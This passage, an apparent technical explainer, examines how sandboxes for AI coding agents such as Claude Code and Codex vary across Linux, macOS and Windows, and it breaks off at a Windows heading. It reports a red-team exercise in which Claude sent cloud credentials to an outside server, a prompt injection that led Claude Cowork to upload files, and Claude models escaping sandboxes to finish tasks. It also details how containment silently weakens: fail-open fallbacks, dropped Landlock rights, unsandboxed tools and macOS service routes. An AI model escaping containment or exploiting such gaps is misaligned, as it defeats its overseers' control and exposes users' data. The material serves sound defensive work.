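# How the containment of AI agents depends on the operating system and platform

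## What a containment claim says and how it can weaken unnoticed

An AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI model that acts by running commands and using tools, not only by producing text. When a developer asks it to fix a failing test, the model replies with commands that search the project, edit files and run the tests again. The model usually runs in a data centre and cannot access the developer's disk, so a program on the developer's machine, called the harness, runs the commands and sends back the output. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) analyses the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Part of a harness's job is to limit what commands can do, and the eleven differ greatly in how much of this they take on. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest, caps the cost and the number of steps, while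 Codex ships a sandbox for three operating systems.

Vendors tend to describe such sandboxes in a single sentence. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits that the user controls "across macOS, Linux, and Windows". The three systems enforce these limits by different means, and not always to the same degree.

### How the operating system confines a command

When the harness starts a command, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory and an owner. To read a disk or open a network connection, the process must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. If the call is for a file, the kernel compares the owner of the process with the file's permissions, then grants or refuses the call.

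The kernel normally checks an agent's commands against the user's permissions. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Codex runs by default with the permissions of a real user and can do everything that user can do. For a developer, that often includes reading the keys to company servers and cloud accounts. The kernel does not distinguish between the developer opening a key file and an agent's command opening it.

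A sandbox adds a further check. It is a restricted environment, enforced from outside the confined program, that limits what the program can read, write or connect to. The harness starts the command with these restrictions attached, and every process the command starts inherits them. Developers build sandboxes from isolation primitives, which are features of an operating system or hypervisor, such as bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and restricted tokens on Windows. The user or an administrator writes a policy, such as a list of writable folders, and the harness translates it into whatever primitives the machine has.

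With the primitives just named, the agent's commands still call the host's kernel, which is known as shared-kernel isolation. A hypervisor, the software that lets one computer run several operating systems side by side, can instead run the commands in a virtual machine, where they call that machine's kernel. This is separate-kernel isolation. It includes microVMs, which are virtual machines with few emulated devices, made to start fast and expose little, and gVisor, a program that answers most system calls itself. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, gives the usual argument for a separate kernel, that a hostile agent would first have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. But Prasakis declines to rank microVMs above Seatbelt in general, because the ranking depends on the threat.

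### The five parts of a claim

A containment claim is a statement that a given agent cannot reach given resources, under stated conditions and against a stated kind of threat. A complete one answers five questions:

1. Who is confined? It may be the agent's shell commands alone, or the harness and its helper programs as well.
2. Which resources are out of reach? Reading, writing and network access each need their own answer.
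3. Against what threat does the limit hold: a mistake, injected instructions, or a determined adversary?
4. What enforces it? A kernel, a hypervisor and a firewall are all candidates, and so is a mere convention that well-behaved programs follow.
5. On what platform conditions does it depend? These include the system's version, installed packages, settings and administrator rights.

"Writes only inside the project, no network" answers the second question and omits the other four.

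A containment claim depends on the threat it covers. A mistaken agent may delete the wrong folder, an agent under injected instructions follows text that somebody planted in a web page, file or email, and a determined adversary skillfully keeps trying until a defense fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine. Its setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside server, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had little basis for flagging them, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and on egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) would have stopped the attack.

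Prompts that ask the user to approve each command are a poor substitute for containment, since users approved about 93% of them in Anthropic's data. The threat levels, from mistaken agent to adversary, also overlap. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox just to finish a task, so a well-meaning agent can test a boundary much as an attacker would.

The field has no common answer to the fourth question. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of source code, covers five agents that rely on Docker containers as their main safety mechanism. Among agents without containers, it reports "strikingly different safety strategies", from human supervision to a language model that judges whether a command is safe.

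### A reference policy

Comparing platforms requires a fixed policy. A suitable one has three clauses: commands may write only in the project folder, may connect only to approved hosts, and may not read the user's credential files.

The policy is realistic, though stricter than common defaults. According to Wiesen, Codex's default mode confines writes to the project and blocks the internet but permits reading almost anywhere. The defaults in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* are similar. Once the user turns on the sandbox, which is off by default, commands can write to the working directory and a temporary one, and they start with no approved hosts. But they can read most of the machine, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`. The credential clause therefore applies only if someone adds it. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, allows expected network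 destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, which comes close to the first two clauses.

Data can leak even when an agent fully complies with the network clause. In a case that an outside researcher disclosed to Anthropic, hidden instructions led Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The upload complied with the clause because it went to Anthropic's own servers, an approved host. Anthropic has since closed that route, but a rule about hosts still restricts only where traffic goes.

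### Five ways the same claim can weaken

Suppose an administrator has checked the reference policy on one machine and now relies on it on another.

The isolation primitive may be missing, with nothing to replace it. Claude Code's sandbox runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows. Anthropic states that on Windows itself, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed, so none of the three clauses holds there. A harness's fallback is what it does when the intended sandbox cannot start. By default, Claude Code fails open, meaning that it runs the command without the sandbox. An administrator can make it fail closed with a setting that stops the program at startup instead. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate computers, fails closed from the outset and aborts the run if a policy does not install.

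Sometimes a weaker primitive replaces a stronger one. OpenAI offers a stronger "elevated" sandbox for Codex on Windows and an "unelevated" one as the fallback. Setting up the elevated sandbox requires administrator rights because it blocks the network with firewall rules. Wiesen built the unelevated prototype without those rights, and it could only set environment variables and similar signals that steer ordinary tools away from the network. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". A program that ignored the signals, maliciously or not, could still connect.

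A third kind of loss can arise when software translates the same policy for different operating systems. Claude Code can mask a credential file, so that commands read a placeholder while a proxy outside the sandbox puts the real secret into requests to approved hosts. The user may supply a pattern that marks the secret part of the file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux skips the rule by default, and commands can read the real file. On macOS, as long as file isolation is on, Claude Code blocks the whole file before it tries the pattern, so the same mistake does not expose the credentials. Toolkits that handle the translation for developers make such differences harder to notice. Microsoft (2026) has previewed one, the Microsoft Execution Containers SDK, with the stated purpose of sparing developers the low-level details.

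Setups can also differ in which of the agent's tools and helper processes run inside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in a virtual machine, everything it starts is inside the same boundary. On a laptop with only the built-in sandbox, the boundary covers only shell commands. The agent's file-reading tool, its web tool and any local MCP servers (helper programs that give an agent extra tools) run outside it. A rule that blocks shell commands from accessing a file therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool, which has separate permission rules. For this reason, Anthropic calls the shell sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says more generally that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if the agent has access to an unsandboxed helper tool.

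The last of the five is an unmet precondition, where the right primitive exists but a version, a setting or a missing administrator right keeps it from working. On Linux, both Codex and Claude Code depend on bubblewrap, which needs the kernel's permission to create user namespaces. These give a process its own restricted view of the system. On Ubuntu 24.04 that permission is off by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells users of that release to load an extra security profile, and adds that on Ubuntu 25.04 the ordinary package should work without one. The same package can therefore behave differently on two releases of one distribution. An unmet precondition often leads to one of the earlier losses, because the fallback then determines whether the command runs unconfined, runs under weaker confinement, or does not run.

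### What counts as silent

Silent weakening is a loss of protection that the person relying on the claim is not told about when it happens. The definition refers to a specific person because the same event can be silent for one person and obvious to another.

The clearest case of unnoticed weakening is a harness that skips a policy file because of a stray comma and reports nothing to anyone. In September 2026, GitHub released a tool for checking the company-wide settings of its Copilot assistant because malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced" (quoted in Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*).

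A warning in a log is harder to classify, because an investigator will find it afterwards but only people who read the log at the time will see it when it matters. The same is true of a diagnostic that someone has to run. If Claude Code cannot parse an IPv6 address in a list of forbidden hosts, that entry blocks nothing. Anthropic directs users who want to find unreliable spellings to a separate command, `claude doctor`, and users who never run it get no warning.

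Containment can also weaken unnoticed when a warning reaches the wrong person. According to OpenAI, Codex shows a startup warning when bubblewrap is missing or cannot create the namespace it needs. The developer at the terminal sees this warning, but an administrator who has assured an auditor that every agent in the company runs in a sandbox may not.

A limit stated only in documentation is the most debatable case. Anthropic discloses the lack of a sandbox on native Windows at the top of its page, and *RecreationWorld* states that its measures on Android "do not establish hard network isolation". But people may read the documentation months before the loss occurs, or never, so such a limit counts as silent unless the software also gives notice. "Silent" describes what the person relying on the containment learns when the loss occurs and does not assign blame.

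### Bugs and deliberate choices

This kind of weakening happens while every component works as designed. For example, if the harness has no sandbox for a Windows machine, a patch won't help. With a bug, the enforcement fails to do what its design requires, and a patch fixes it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything, in one case through the settings of a freshly downloaded project. The fix was to delay applying such settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

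A user can also loosen a setting knowingly, and perhaps sensibly, by selecting the Codex mode called `danger-full-access` or telling Claude Code to run Docker commands outside the sandbox. But people copy settings between machines. Claude Code has an option that lets its Linux sandbox start inside a container, and Anthropic warns that it "considerably weakens security" and should be used only where the outer container already isolates the agent. A developer may accept that trade-off and later copy the settings file to a machine with no outer container.

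Other people's settings can also weaken containment. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's own settings could override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox, even though the user had loosened nothing. A weakening is a knowing choice only if the person who relies on the containment claim made that choice, on the machine where it now applies. Otherwise, the weakening is silent.

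### What each kind of evidence can establish

Documentation shows what a vendor designed and disclosed at a given date, but not that the boundary holds or that anyone read it. Source code is better evidence that a mechanism exists, but it does not show that the mechanism is active on a particular machine. Evidence from source code also goes out of date quickly. When Barbaste and colleagues compared the same harnesses one quarter apart, they had to substantially revise three of their earlier observations.

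Experiments show what happened with one version in one configuration. A successful escape refutes a containment claim for that set-up, while a failed attempt supports the claim only against the methods the testers tried. Advisories and incident reports prove that a guarantee failed, often in named versions. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many installations ran without trouble.

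In Prasakis's survey of 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% said they run the agents in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through a professional network, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech forums, and treats the result as an anecdotal signal. Usage data, such as Anthropic's 93% approval rate, record what users did rather than what they say they did, but they come from one vendor's product and don't show what users believed. To count how often deployers are misled, a study would need to record both what each person thought the sandbox did and what it was actually doing on their machine.

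## Linux: kernel features that vary by version and distribution

On Linux, a harness builds a sandbox from several kernel features, chiefly namespaces, seccomp filters and Landlock. Kernel developers added these at different times and for different purposes. Each feature covers a different part of the reference policy and has different host requirements, so two Linux machines can enforce different parts of the same policy.

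### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A namespace gives a process its own version of something that all processes normally share. A mount namespace has its own arrangement of folders and disks, a network namespace has its own network interfaces, and a PID namespace has its own list of processes. Creating most kinds requires administrator privileges, but any process can create a user namespace unless the distribution blocks it. Inside a new user namespace, the process holds every capability, Linux's term for the individual powers that together make up administrator privileges. These capabilities apply only to what belongs to the new namespace, but they are enough to create the other kinds.

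bubblewrap is a small command-line program that uses this route to confine other programs. When a harness starts a command through it, bubblewrap

1. creates a user namespace and, with the powers gained there, a mount namespace and usually a network and a PID namespace;
2. sets up an empty file tree in memory;
3. attaches the host folders that the harness has listed, each one read-only or writable;
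4. switches to this tree, gives up its powers and runs the command.

To keep writes inside the project, the harness mounts the disk read-only and the project folder writable on top of it. To hide credentials, it places an empty folder over `~/.ssh`. The network clause is harder to enforce because a new network namespace contains only a loopback interface, which lets the processes inside talk to each other but cuts off all outside hosts, including the approved ones. To allow some hosts, the harness has to run a proxy outside the sandbox and give the command a socket that leads to it. The kernel then blocks every other route to the network, but the proxy enforces the list of approved hosts.

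According to the kernel's *Landlock* documentation (Salaün, 2026), namespaces are "not designed for access-control", lack fine-grained restrictions, and are complex enough to cause security problems when untrusted processes can manipulate them.

### Seccomp filters

A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs before each system call. Based on the call's number and arguments, the filter allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. Child processes inherit the filter and cannot remove it.

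The filter can check only numeric values, so when a command opens a file, it gets the memory address of the file's name but can't read the name stored there. This means it can't distinguish a project file from a private key and contributes almost nothing to the two file clauses. It can block internet sockets entirely, which is stricter than allowing a list of approved hosts. Its main value is reducing how much of the kernel a hostile command can attack.

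A filter that lists forbidden system calls also becomes outdated, because it does not block calls that later kernels add. Some newer calls pass their options in a memory structure that the filter cannot read. For example, `clone3` starts a process and can create namespaces at the same time. A filter can block or allow all `clone3` calls, but it cannot allow only those that create no namespaces.

To get around this limit, the Linux kernel can pause a call and pass it to a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox that can read the relevant memory. But another thread can change the memory after the supervisor has checked it. Salaün warns in the documentation that such race conditions are a risk whenever ordinary programs, rather than the kernel, enforce restrictions on kernel resources.

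### Landlock

Landlock lets any process restrict itself without administrator rights or namespaces. The process lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing files or opening TCP connections, and adds rules that allow some of these actions for a particular folder or port. Once the process enforces this ruleset, the kernel denies every listed action that no rule allows, for the calling thread and all its later children. Nobody can remove the restrictions afterwards, though the process can add more. A harness can do this in a new child process just before the agent's command starts.

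Landlock works well for restricting writes, since the harness can list all the write actions and allow them only in the project. It is too coarse for restricting network access because its rules specify ports rather than hosts, so a rule that opens port 443 for an approved server also opens it for an attacker's server.

The credential clause is also awkward to enforce with Landlock, because its rules can only grant access, and a single rule anywhere along a file's path is enough to grant it. So a harness can't allow reads across the home folder and then exempt `~/.ssh`. It has to list the readable folders one by one and leave out the credentials, whereas bubblewrap can hide them by mounting an empty directory over `~/.ssh`.

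Salaün lists actions that even the newest version of Landlock cannot yet restrict, including viewing a file's metadata and changing its permissions, owner or timestamps. A rule that allows writes only inside the project therefore protects the contents of files outside it, but the agent can still change those files' attributes wherever the user's ordinary permissions allow it. The rules also don't apply to files that the process opened before it restricted itself.

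A harness can combine Landlock with bubblewrap if bubblewrap builds its file tree before Landlock's file restrictions take effect, because a process under those restrictions cannot mount anything.

### How a program adapts to the kernel's Landlock version

Landlock has gained features in stages, each identified by an application binary interface (ABI) version number. A program that follows the kernel documentation checks the kernel's ABI version, removes any rights that version doesn't support from its list of rights to restrict, and enforces the rest.

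The table shows what each ABI added. The kernel releases for ABIs 1 to 10 come from *compat.rs*, a source file in Landlock's Rust library.

| ABI | First kernel | What programs can newly control | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files | Landlock gives no protection |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between folders | The kernel denies all such moves |
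| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating (shortening or emptying) files | Commands can truncate files outside the project |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP, by port | TCP is unrestricted |
| 5 | 6.10 | Special commands to devices | Device commands are unrestricted |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract UNIX sockets | Commands can signal and contact processes outside the sandbox |
| 7 | 6.15 | Logging of denied actions | The same actions stay blocked |
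| 8 | 7.0 | Restricting all threads of a process at once | Threads that are already running stay unrestricted |
| 9 | 7.1 | UNIX sockets that have a file path | Commands can contact local services through them |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP, by port, and muting of chosen log entries | UDP is unrestricted |
| 11 | 7.3 | Blocking privilege gains in the same step as enforcement | The program needs a separate call |
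| 12 | 7.4 (expected) | Capabilities and namespaces | Landlock limits neither |

The last two rows are recent. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, submitted the change behind ABI 11 in August. Linux 7.3, which contains it, came out on 18 October, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. ABI 12 is in the October documentation but not in 7.3. The next kernel, 7.4, was still a release candidate on 8 November, according to Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*. The newest documentation therefore describes controls that no released kernel has.

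The gap in ABI 1 may break a build, but it doesn't weaken the sandbox, because the kernel denies all moves between folders. ABI 3 matters more for the reference policy, because Landlock on Linux 5.13 to 6.1 cannot stop a command from truncating a file that it isn't allowed to write to. The policy's write clause therefore doesn't fully hold on those versions. ABI 9 matters because programs such as Docker and SSH agents, which run outside the sandbox with their own privileges, take requests over UNIX sockets.

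The kernel's version number is only a rough guide to its ABI, because distributors patch their kernels. Landlock can also be unavailable on a recent kernel, because it must be both built into the kernel and on the list of security modules that start at boot. In Salaün's example, a machine's list contains AppArmor and three other modules but not Landlock, so an administrator has to add it and reboot.

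Upgrading the kernel does not tighten an existing Landlock sandbox. A program restricts only the rights it lists, so a harness written for ABI 3 enforces no TCP rules on Linux 7.3. Salaün presents this as deliberate, because a sandbox that became stricter after a system update could break applications. The sandbox enforces only the restrictions that the harness lists and the kernel supports, so both must be recent for newer restrictions to apply.

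### A "no outgoing TCP" rule on Linux 6.6

Suppose a harness must confine writes to the project folder and block all outgoing TCP connections. It lists write actions and TCP connections as restricted, then adds one rule that allows writes in the project folder. Because no rule allows TCP connections, a kernel with Landlock ABI 4 or later denies them all.

On Linux 6.6, which has Landlock ABI 3, the same harness queries the ABI version and gets 3. Following the documentation's pattern, it removes the TCP right from its list, along with everything else added after ABI 3. The kernel accepts the shortened list and enforces it without an error. It blocks the agent's command from writing outside the project, but the command can still open a TCP connection because the list no longer covers TCP.

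The harness's compatibility code, not the kernel, fails open here, and it does so silently. If the harness had skipped the version check and submitted its full list, Linux 6.6 would have rejected the ruleset with an error.

From Linux 6.7 to 7.1, Landlock can restrict TCP but not UDP, which carries most DNS queries and some web traffic, so it can't block all network access. Early kernels also mistakenly applied the TCP rules to some other protocols, such as SCTP, but kernels with the bug fix no longer restrict them. A new network namespace is more dependable for a complete ban because it covers all these protocols on any kernel that allows it.

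### The argument over best effort

The documentation strongly recommends this pattern, which it calls best effort. Salaün argues that a developer who ships one program to many machines cannot know which kernel each machine runs, so it is safer to protect users as much as each kernel permits. A program that required the newest ABI would protect nobody on machines with older kernels. The same reasoning underlies the advice that most programs should not check whether the kernel has fixed known bugs. A program that disabled its sandbox because of an unfixed bug could leave the system less secure than one that kept using it.

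This is convincing for a program that confines itself, such as a document viewer that guards against flaws in its own code. The viewer's users take no extra risks because of the sandbox, and most don't know it exists, so even a partial sandbox leaves them safer than none.

An agent's user, however, may turn off approval prompts or leave the agent running overnight on a machine full of credentials, believing that its commands cannot reach the network. If the harness has dropped the TCP rule, the user has accepted a risk based on false information, and may be worse off than if they had supervised the agent closely without a sandbox. The objection is therefore more to the claim of protection than to best-effort enforcement, which does no harm as long as the harness accurately reports which restrictions are in force.

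The Rust library's comments describe best effort as a sane choice for most uses, but they also mention security applications that need a guaranteed minimum of restrictions before they launch an untrusted component, and a harness fits that description well.

### How libraries and tools handle missing rights

The sample code in the kernel documentation gives little warning when Landlock support is missing or incomplete. If the kernel has no Landlock, the code prints a message and returns success. If the kernel lacks only some access rights, the code drops them from the policy and prints nothing. Any binding or tool that copies this pattern also drops unsupported rights without reporting it to the caller.

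The Landlock library for Rust also ignores unsupported features by default, but it reports whether the kernel enforces the ruleset fully, partially or not at all. In the TCP example, it would report "partially". That is an improvement, but it doesn't identify the missing right. A harness that lost only the device rule of ABI 5 would get the same result as one that lost its whole network policy. The library returns the result to the harness's code, so the user sees it only if the developer chose to display it.

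Developers who want more than a report can set one of two stricter levels. With a hard requirement, a missing right causes an error, and the developer can stop the launch. With a soft requirement, it cancels the entire ruleset. The soft level is for programs that would break under partial rules, such as those that must move files between folders, which ABI 1 always denies. It would be a poor choice for an agent, because a missing TCP right would also cancel the file protection.

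The levels can also be mixed. One of the library's examples requires every feature in ABI 1 and uses later additions if the kernel supports them. A harness that guarantees "no outgoing TCP" could likewise include the TCP right among the features it requires.

landrun, a command-line tool that runs a program under Landlock, has the opposite default to the Rust library. It stops with an error if the kernel lacks a feature it needs, unless the user asks for best effort with an option. The user then knows that a weaker sandbox is possible, though not which rights are missing on a given machine.

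### When the distribution restricts user namespaces

bubblewrap has no ABI ladder, but it depends on user namespaces, and distributions disagree about those. Inside a user namespace, an ordinary program can reach kernel code that only the administrator could reach before, and attackers have repeatedly found exploitable bugs there. Ubuntu therefore restricts them through AppArmor, a security module that applies a profile of permissions to each program. On Ubuntu 24.04, a program without a suitable profile can still create a user namespace but gets no capabilities inside it. bubblewrap then fails when it tries to set up its mounts or its network.

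The extra profile that OpenAI recommends for that release lets bubblewrap use capabilities while it builds the sandbox but withholds them from the commands it starts, so other programs can't use bubblewrap to escape Ubuntu's restriction. The profile applies only to the program at a particular location, so a harness that ships its own copy of bubblewrap in another folder may still fail on a machine where the system's copy works.

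An administrator can also switch off the restriction for the whole machine. This restores the agent's sandbox but exposes the same kernel code to every other program.

An older solution is to install bubblewrap as a setuid program, which starts with the administrator's powers no matter who runs it. It can then create mount and network namespaces directly and give up its powers before it starts the command. Debian shipped bubblewrap this way while it kept unprivileged user namespaces off, until Debian 11 in 2021. A flaw in the setuid version could give a local user control of the machine, whereas the ordinary version never has more power than the user who runs it.

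The two versions also behave differently inside other sandboxes. An unprivileged process must set the `no_new_privs` flag before it can use Landlock, and this flag stops the process and its children from gaining privileges through setuid programs. If such a process starts the setuid version of bubblewrap, bubblewrap doesn't get the privileges it needs.

### Sandboxes inside containers

Many teams run agents in containers, which are themselves built from namespaces and seccomp filters. A container shares the host's kernel, so its Landlock version depends on the host and not on the image. An image that enforces TCP and UDP rules on a laptop with Linux 7.2 loses both on a server with Linux 6.6, although no file in the image has changed. (WSL2 runs a Linux kernel of its own, and the version of that kernel is what counts there.)

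bubblewrap has more trouble in this setting. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks the creation of new namespaces in an unprivileged container, so bubblewrap may not start at all. Where the container does allow it, the next obstacle is `/proc`, the folder in which Linux lists running processes. bubblewrap normally gives the command a fresh `/proc` that shows only the processes inside the sandbox. But container software usually covers parts of the container's own `/proc`, and the kernel won't let an unprivileged process mount a new copy in which those parts are visible again.

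A weaker nested mode, such as Claude Code's, works around this by not mounting a fresh `/proc`. The command then uses the container's `/proc`, which can reveal information about other processes in the container. This matters little if the container holds only the agent and its project, but if it also holds the harness's credentials, the inner sandbox protects them less well.

Landlock needs no namespaces, so it avoids this problem as long as the container's seccomp filter permits Landlock's system calls. But containers often use OverlayFS, which stacks several folders, called layers, and presents them as one. Landlock treats the layers and the combined view as separate sets of files, so a rule for a folder in one layer has no effect on the combined view that the command uses.

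### Sandlock's comparison of Linux mechanisms

Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that none of the usual mechanisms fits an agent on a developer's machine. Such an agent runs many short commands, often without administrator rights, and needs some network access. They argue that containers and microVMs require managing images and delay the start of every command, and that gVisor slows down build tools and sometimes breaks them. bubblewrap and the similar tool firejail start quickly, but they cannot limit network access to particular hosts or change the policy while a command is running.

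Their own tool, Sandlock, enforces rules in two layers. Landlock and a seccomp filter enforce fixed rules, such as which folders are writable. A supervisor makes decisions at run time, such as whether a given host is approved. The supervisor avoids the race described earlier by copying the destination address, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. If neither layer can enforce a rule soundly, Sandlock denies the operation. It also refuses to start below Landlock ABI 6, so the situation in the TCP example cannot arise.

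Wang and Zheng are arguing for a tool they built, and they use criteria that Sandlock was designed to meet. Their point about bubblewrap is true of the program alone, but Claude Code adds a proxy that filters hosts. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's start, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish, but Wang and Zheng ran no such benchmark on bubblewrap, gVisor or a microVM. They also tested ten actions, and Sandlock allowed or blocked each one as intended, which shows that its rules take effect but not that they would withstand an attacker. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and recommend a microVM when hostile tenants share a machine.

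Sandlock still depends on the host. It needs no namespaces, but it requires Linux 6.12 or later, whereas bubblewrap runs on old kernels if user namespaces are available. Ubuntu 24.04 first shipped with Linux 6.8, which has Landlock ABI 4. On that system, Sandlock won't start and bubblewrap fails without its AppArmor profile. Wang and Zheng ran their tests on a derivative of Ubuntu 24.04, but with Linux 6.18 and unprivileged user namespaces enabled.

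## macOS and Windows: what each system offers for confining an agent

On a Mac, a harness can express most of the reference policy in a few lines of rules, and the kernel enforces them without extra software or administrator rights. Windows has several isolation features, but OpenAI found none that suited a coding agent, so it built a sandbox from smaller parts. Windows can also run a Linux environment, where an agent can use the Linux sandbox, but with a weaker guarantee for files on the Windows drive.

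### Seatbelt profiles

Seatbelt is the part of macOS that restricts individual processes. Apple uses it to confine its own background services and the apps in the Mac App Store. A harness can use it through `sandbox-exec`, a command-line program that comes with every Mac. `sandbox-exec` reads a list of rules called a profile, applies it to its own process and then replaces itself with the agent's command. Every process the command starts inherits the profile and cannot remove it.

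Each rule allows or denies one kind of operation, either everywhere or only for certain files or addresses. If several rules match, the last one decides. For a developer whose project is in `/Users/ana/shop`, a profile for the reference policy could look like this:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop"))
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/.ssh"))
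(deny network*)
(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:8080"))
```

The write rules cover more than Landlock's do, because `file-write*` includes changes to a file's permissions, owner and timestamps. The credential clause is also easier to express, because a profile can allow reading in general and then deny it for one folder, which Landlock cannot do. The harness also has to allow writes to a temporary folder and a few devices, or many ordinary commands would fail.

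As on Linux, the network clause needs a proxy outside the sandbox, because a Seatbelt rule can specify the local machine or all addresses, but not a particular remote host. The last line of the profile opens only the proxy's local port. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for the Zed code editor's agent, describes this arrangement for macOS and warns that SSH and other tools that ignore proxy settings may not work even after the user has approved a host. These tools can't bypass the proxy, because Seatbelt blocks every other route.

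Seatbelt checks a file's path each time a command tries to use it, so a rule can protect a file that doesn't exist yet. bubblewrap sets up its mounts once, before the command starts. This difference affects how well Zed can protect Git's metadata, the folder of settings and history that Git keeps inside a project. Zed makes that folder read-only because Git can run programs named in it, and might do so later, outside the sandbox. Zed warns that on Linux and in WSL the protection covers only what exists when the sandbox starts, so it may miss metadata created later, but it gives no such warning for macOS.

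Seatbelt compares its rules with a file's real location, so a rule written for an alias has no effect. Some familiar macOS paths are aliases, such as `/tmp`, which points to `/private/tmp`. If a profile allows writes to an alias, the writes fail and the developer soon notices. If a profile denies access to an alias, the rule protects nothing and no error appears. A harness therefore has to resolve aliases before it writes the profile.

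### System services and Apple Events

The sample profile starts with `(allow default)`, which permits every operation that no later rule denies. The profile covers all three clauses of the reference policy, but it would be a poor sandbox because a Mac program can do a lot without opening a file or a network connection itself.

Programs on macOS rely on background services to open apps, read the clipboard, record sound and look up passwords. They contact these services through Mach messages, the kernel's message system. The services run outside the sandbox with their own permissions. If a command uses one of them to start a program, that program is not the command's child process, so it doesn't inherit the command's sandbox profile.

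For this reason, Zed's profile denies access to system services except a list that developer tools need. The list excludes LaunchServices and launchd, which can start processes outside the sandbox, and the clipboard and audio capture services.

Many Mac programs store passwords in the Keychain, an encrypted store that they query through a system service. A rule that hides `~/.ssh` does not block those queries, so a claim that the agent "cannot read credentials" is incomplete unless the profile also covers the Keychain.

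Apple Events, the messages one app uses to tell another what to do, raise a similar problem. A script written in AppleScript, Apple's language for automating apps, can use them to ask Finder to move a file or Mail to send a message. The receiving app acts with its own permissions, and the sender's profile doesn't restrict it. macOS asks the user before one app controls another for the first time, but it saves the answer and usually attributes a command's request to the terminal or editor that started the command. An agent's commands can therefore use permission that a developer gave a terminal for an unrelated script. Seatbelt treats sending Apple Events as a separate operation, so a profile can deny it.

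Blocking every service isn't practical because some command-line tools, for example, use one to verify website certificates. Each harness's developers have to decide which services its users need. Two products that both use Seatbelt can therefore enforce the same file rules but differ in what a command can do through system services.

### Apple's support for sandbox-exec

Apple's manual page for `sandbox-exec` marks the command as deprecated, so Apple may remove it. The page directs developers to App Sandbox, which Mac App Store apps use. App Sandbox relies on the same kernel mechanism, but a developer chooses an app's permissions from Apple's list and fixes them when signing the app. The developer of a harness can't set permissions this way, because the agent's commands aren't known in advance and the user picks the project folder at run time.

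Apple has also not published a reference for the profile language. Comments in the profiles that come with macOS describe the rules as a private interface that may change without notice. Harness developers have learned the language from those profiles and from one another's work.

Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` years ago but has not removed it. A sudden removal is unlikely because the Swift Package Manager, which Apple maintains, uses the command to confine code that it runs while building a package. Still, a vendor that relies on `sandbox-exec` has no commitment from Apple that a given rule will have the same effect in the next release of macOS.

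A change would probably be noticed in some cases. If a profile names an operation that macOS no longer recognises, `sandbox-exec` rejects the profile and the command doesn't start. If Apple adds a new kind of operation, a profile that starts with `(deny default)` blocks it, while one that starts with `(allow default)` permits it. A profile that denies by default is therefore safer across upgrades, although it is more likely to break tools.

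Seatbelt also normally prevents a process that already has a profile from applying a second one. A Swift build can therefore fail inside an agent's sandbox, because the package manager tries to start its own. The developer can turn off the package manager's sandbox and keep the agent's, but a less careful developer may run the whole build outside the agent's sandbox.

### Why OpenAI rejected three Windows features

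In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let Codex run without restrictions. Wiesen, who built the sandbox that OpenAI described in May 2026, first considered three existing Windows features.

AppContainer is the closest equivalent to Seatbelt on Windows. Windows gives the confined program an extra identity, and the program can use only resources that are open to that identity or to a capability the developer declared, such as internet access. Wiesen regarded AppContainer as a real boundary, enforced by the operating system, but a poor fit for Codex because it is meant for apps whose exact needs are known in advance. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the agent chooses.

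Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine that opens with a fresh Windows desktop and disappears when the user closes it. It isolates programs more strongly and runs almost any software. But Codex is meant to work on the developer's own files with the tools already installed, and a fresh desktop has neither. OpenAI would have had to set up each virtual machine and build a connection to the host. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so many users could not have run it.

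Integrity levels looked simpler. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high integrity, and a process can't write to anything above its own level, even if the file's permissions would allow it. OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at the low level and labelled the project folder low as well, without administrator rights. But the folder's label would have applied to every low-integrity process on the machine, so other programs run at that level because they aren't trusted could also have written to the developer's source code. By default, integrity levels also don't stop a process from reading higher-level files, so they would not have enforced the credential clause.

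### How a write-restricted token limits writes

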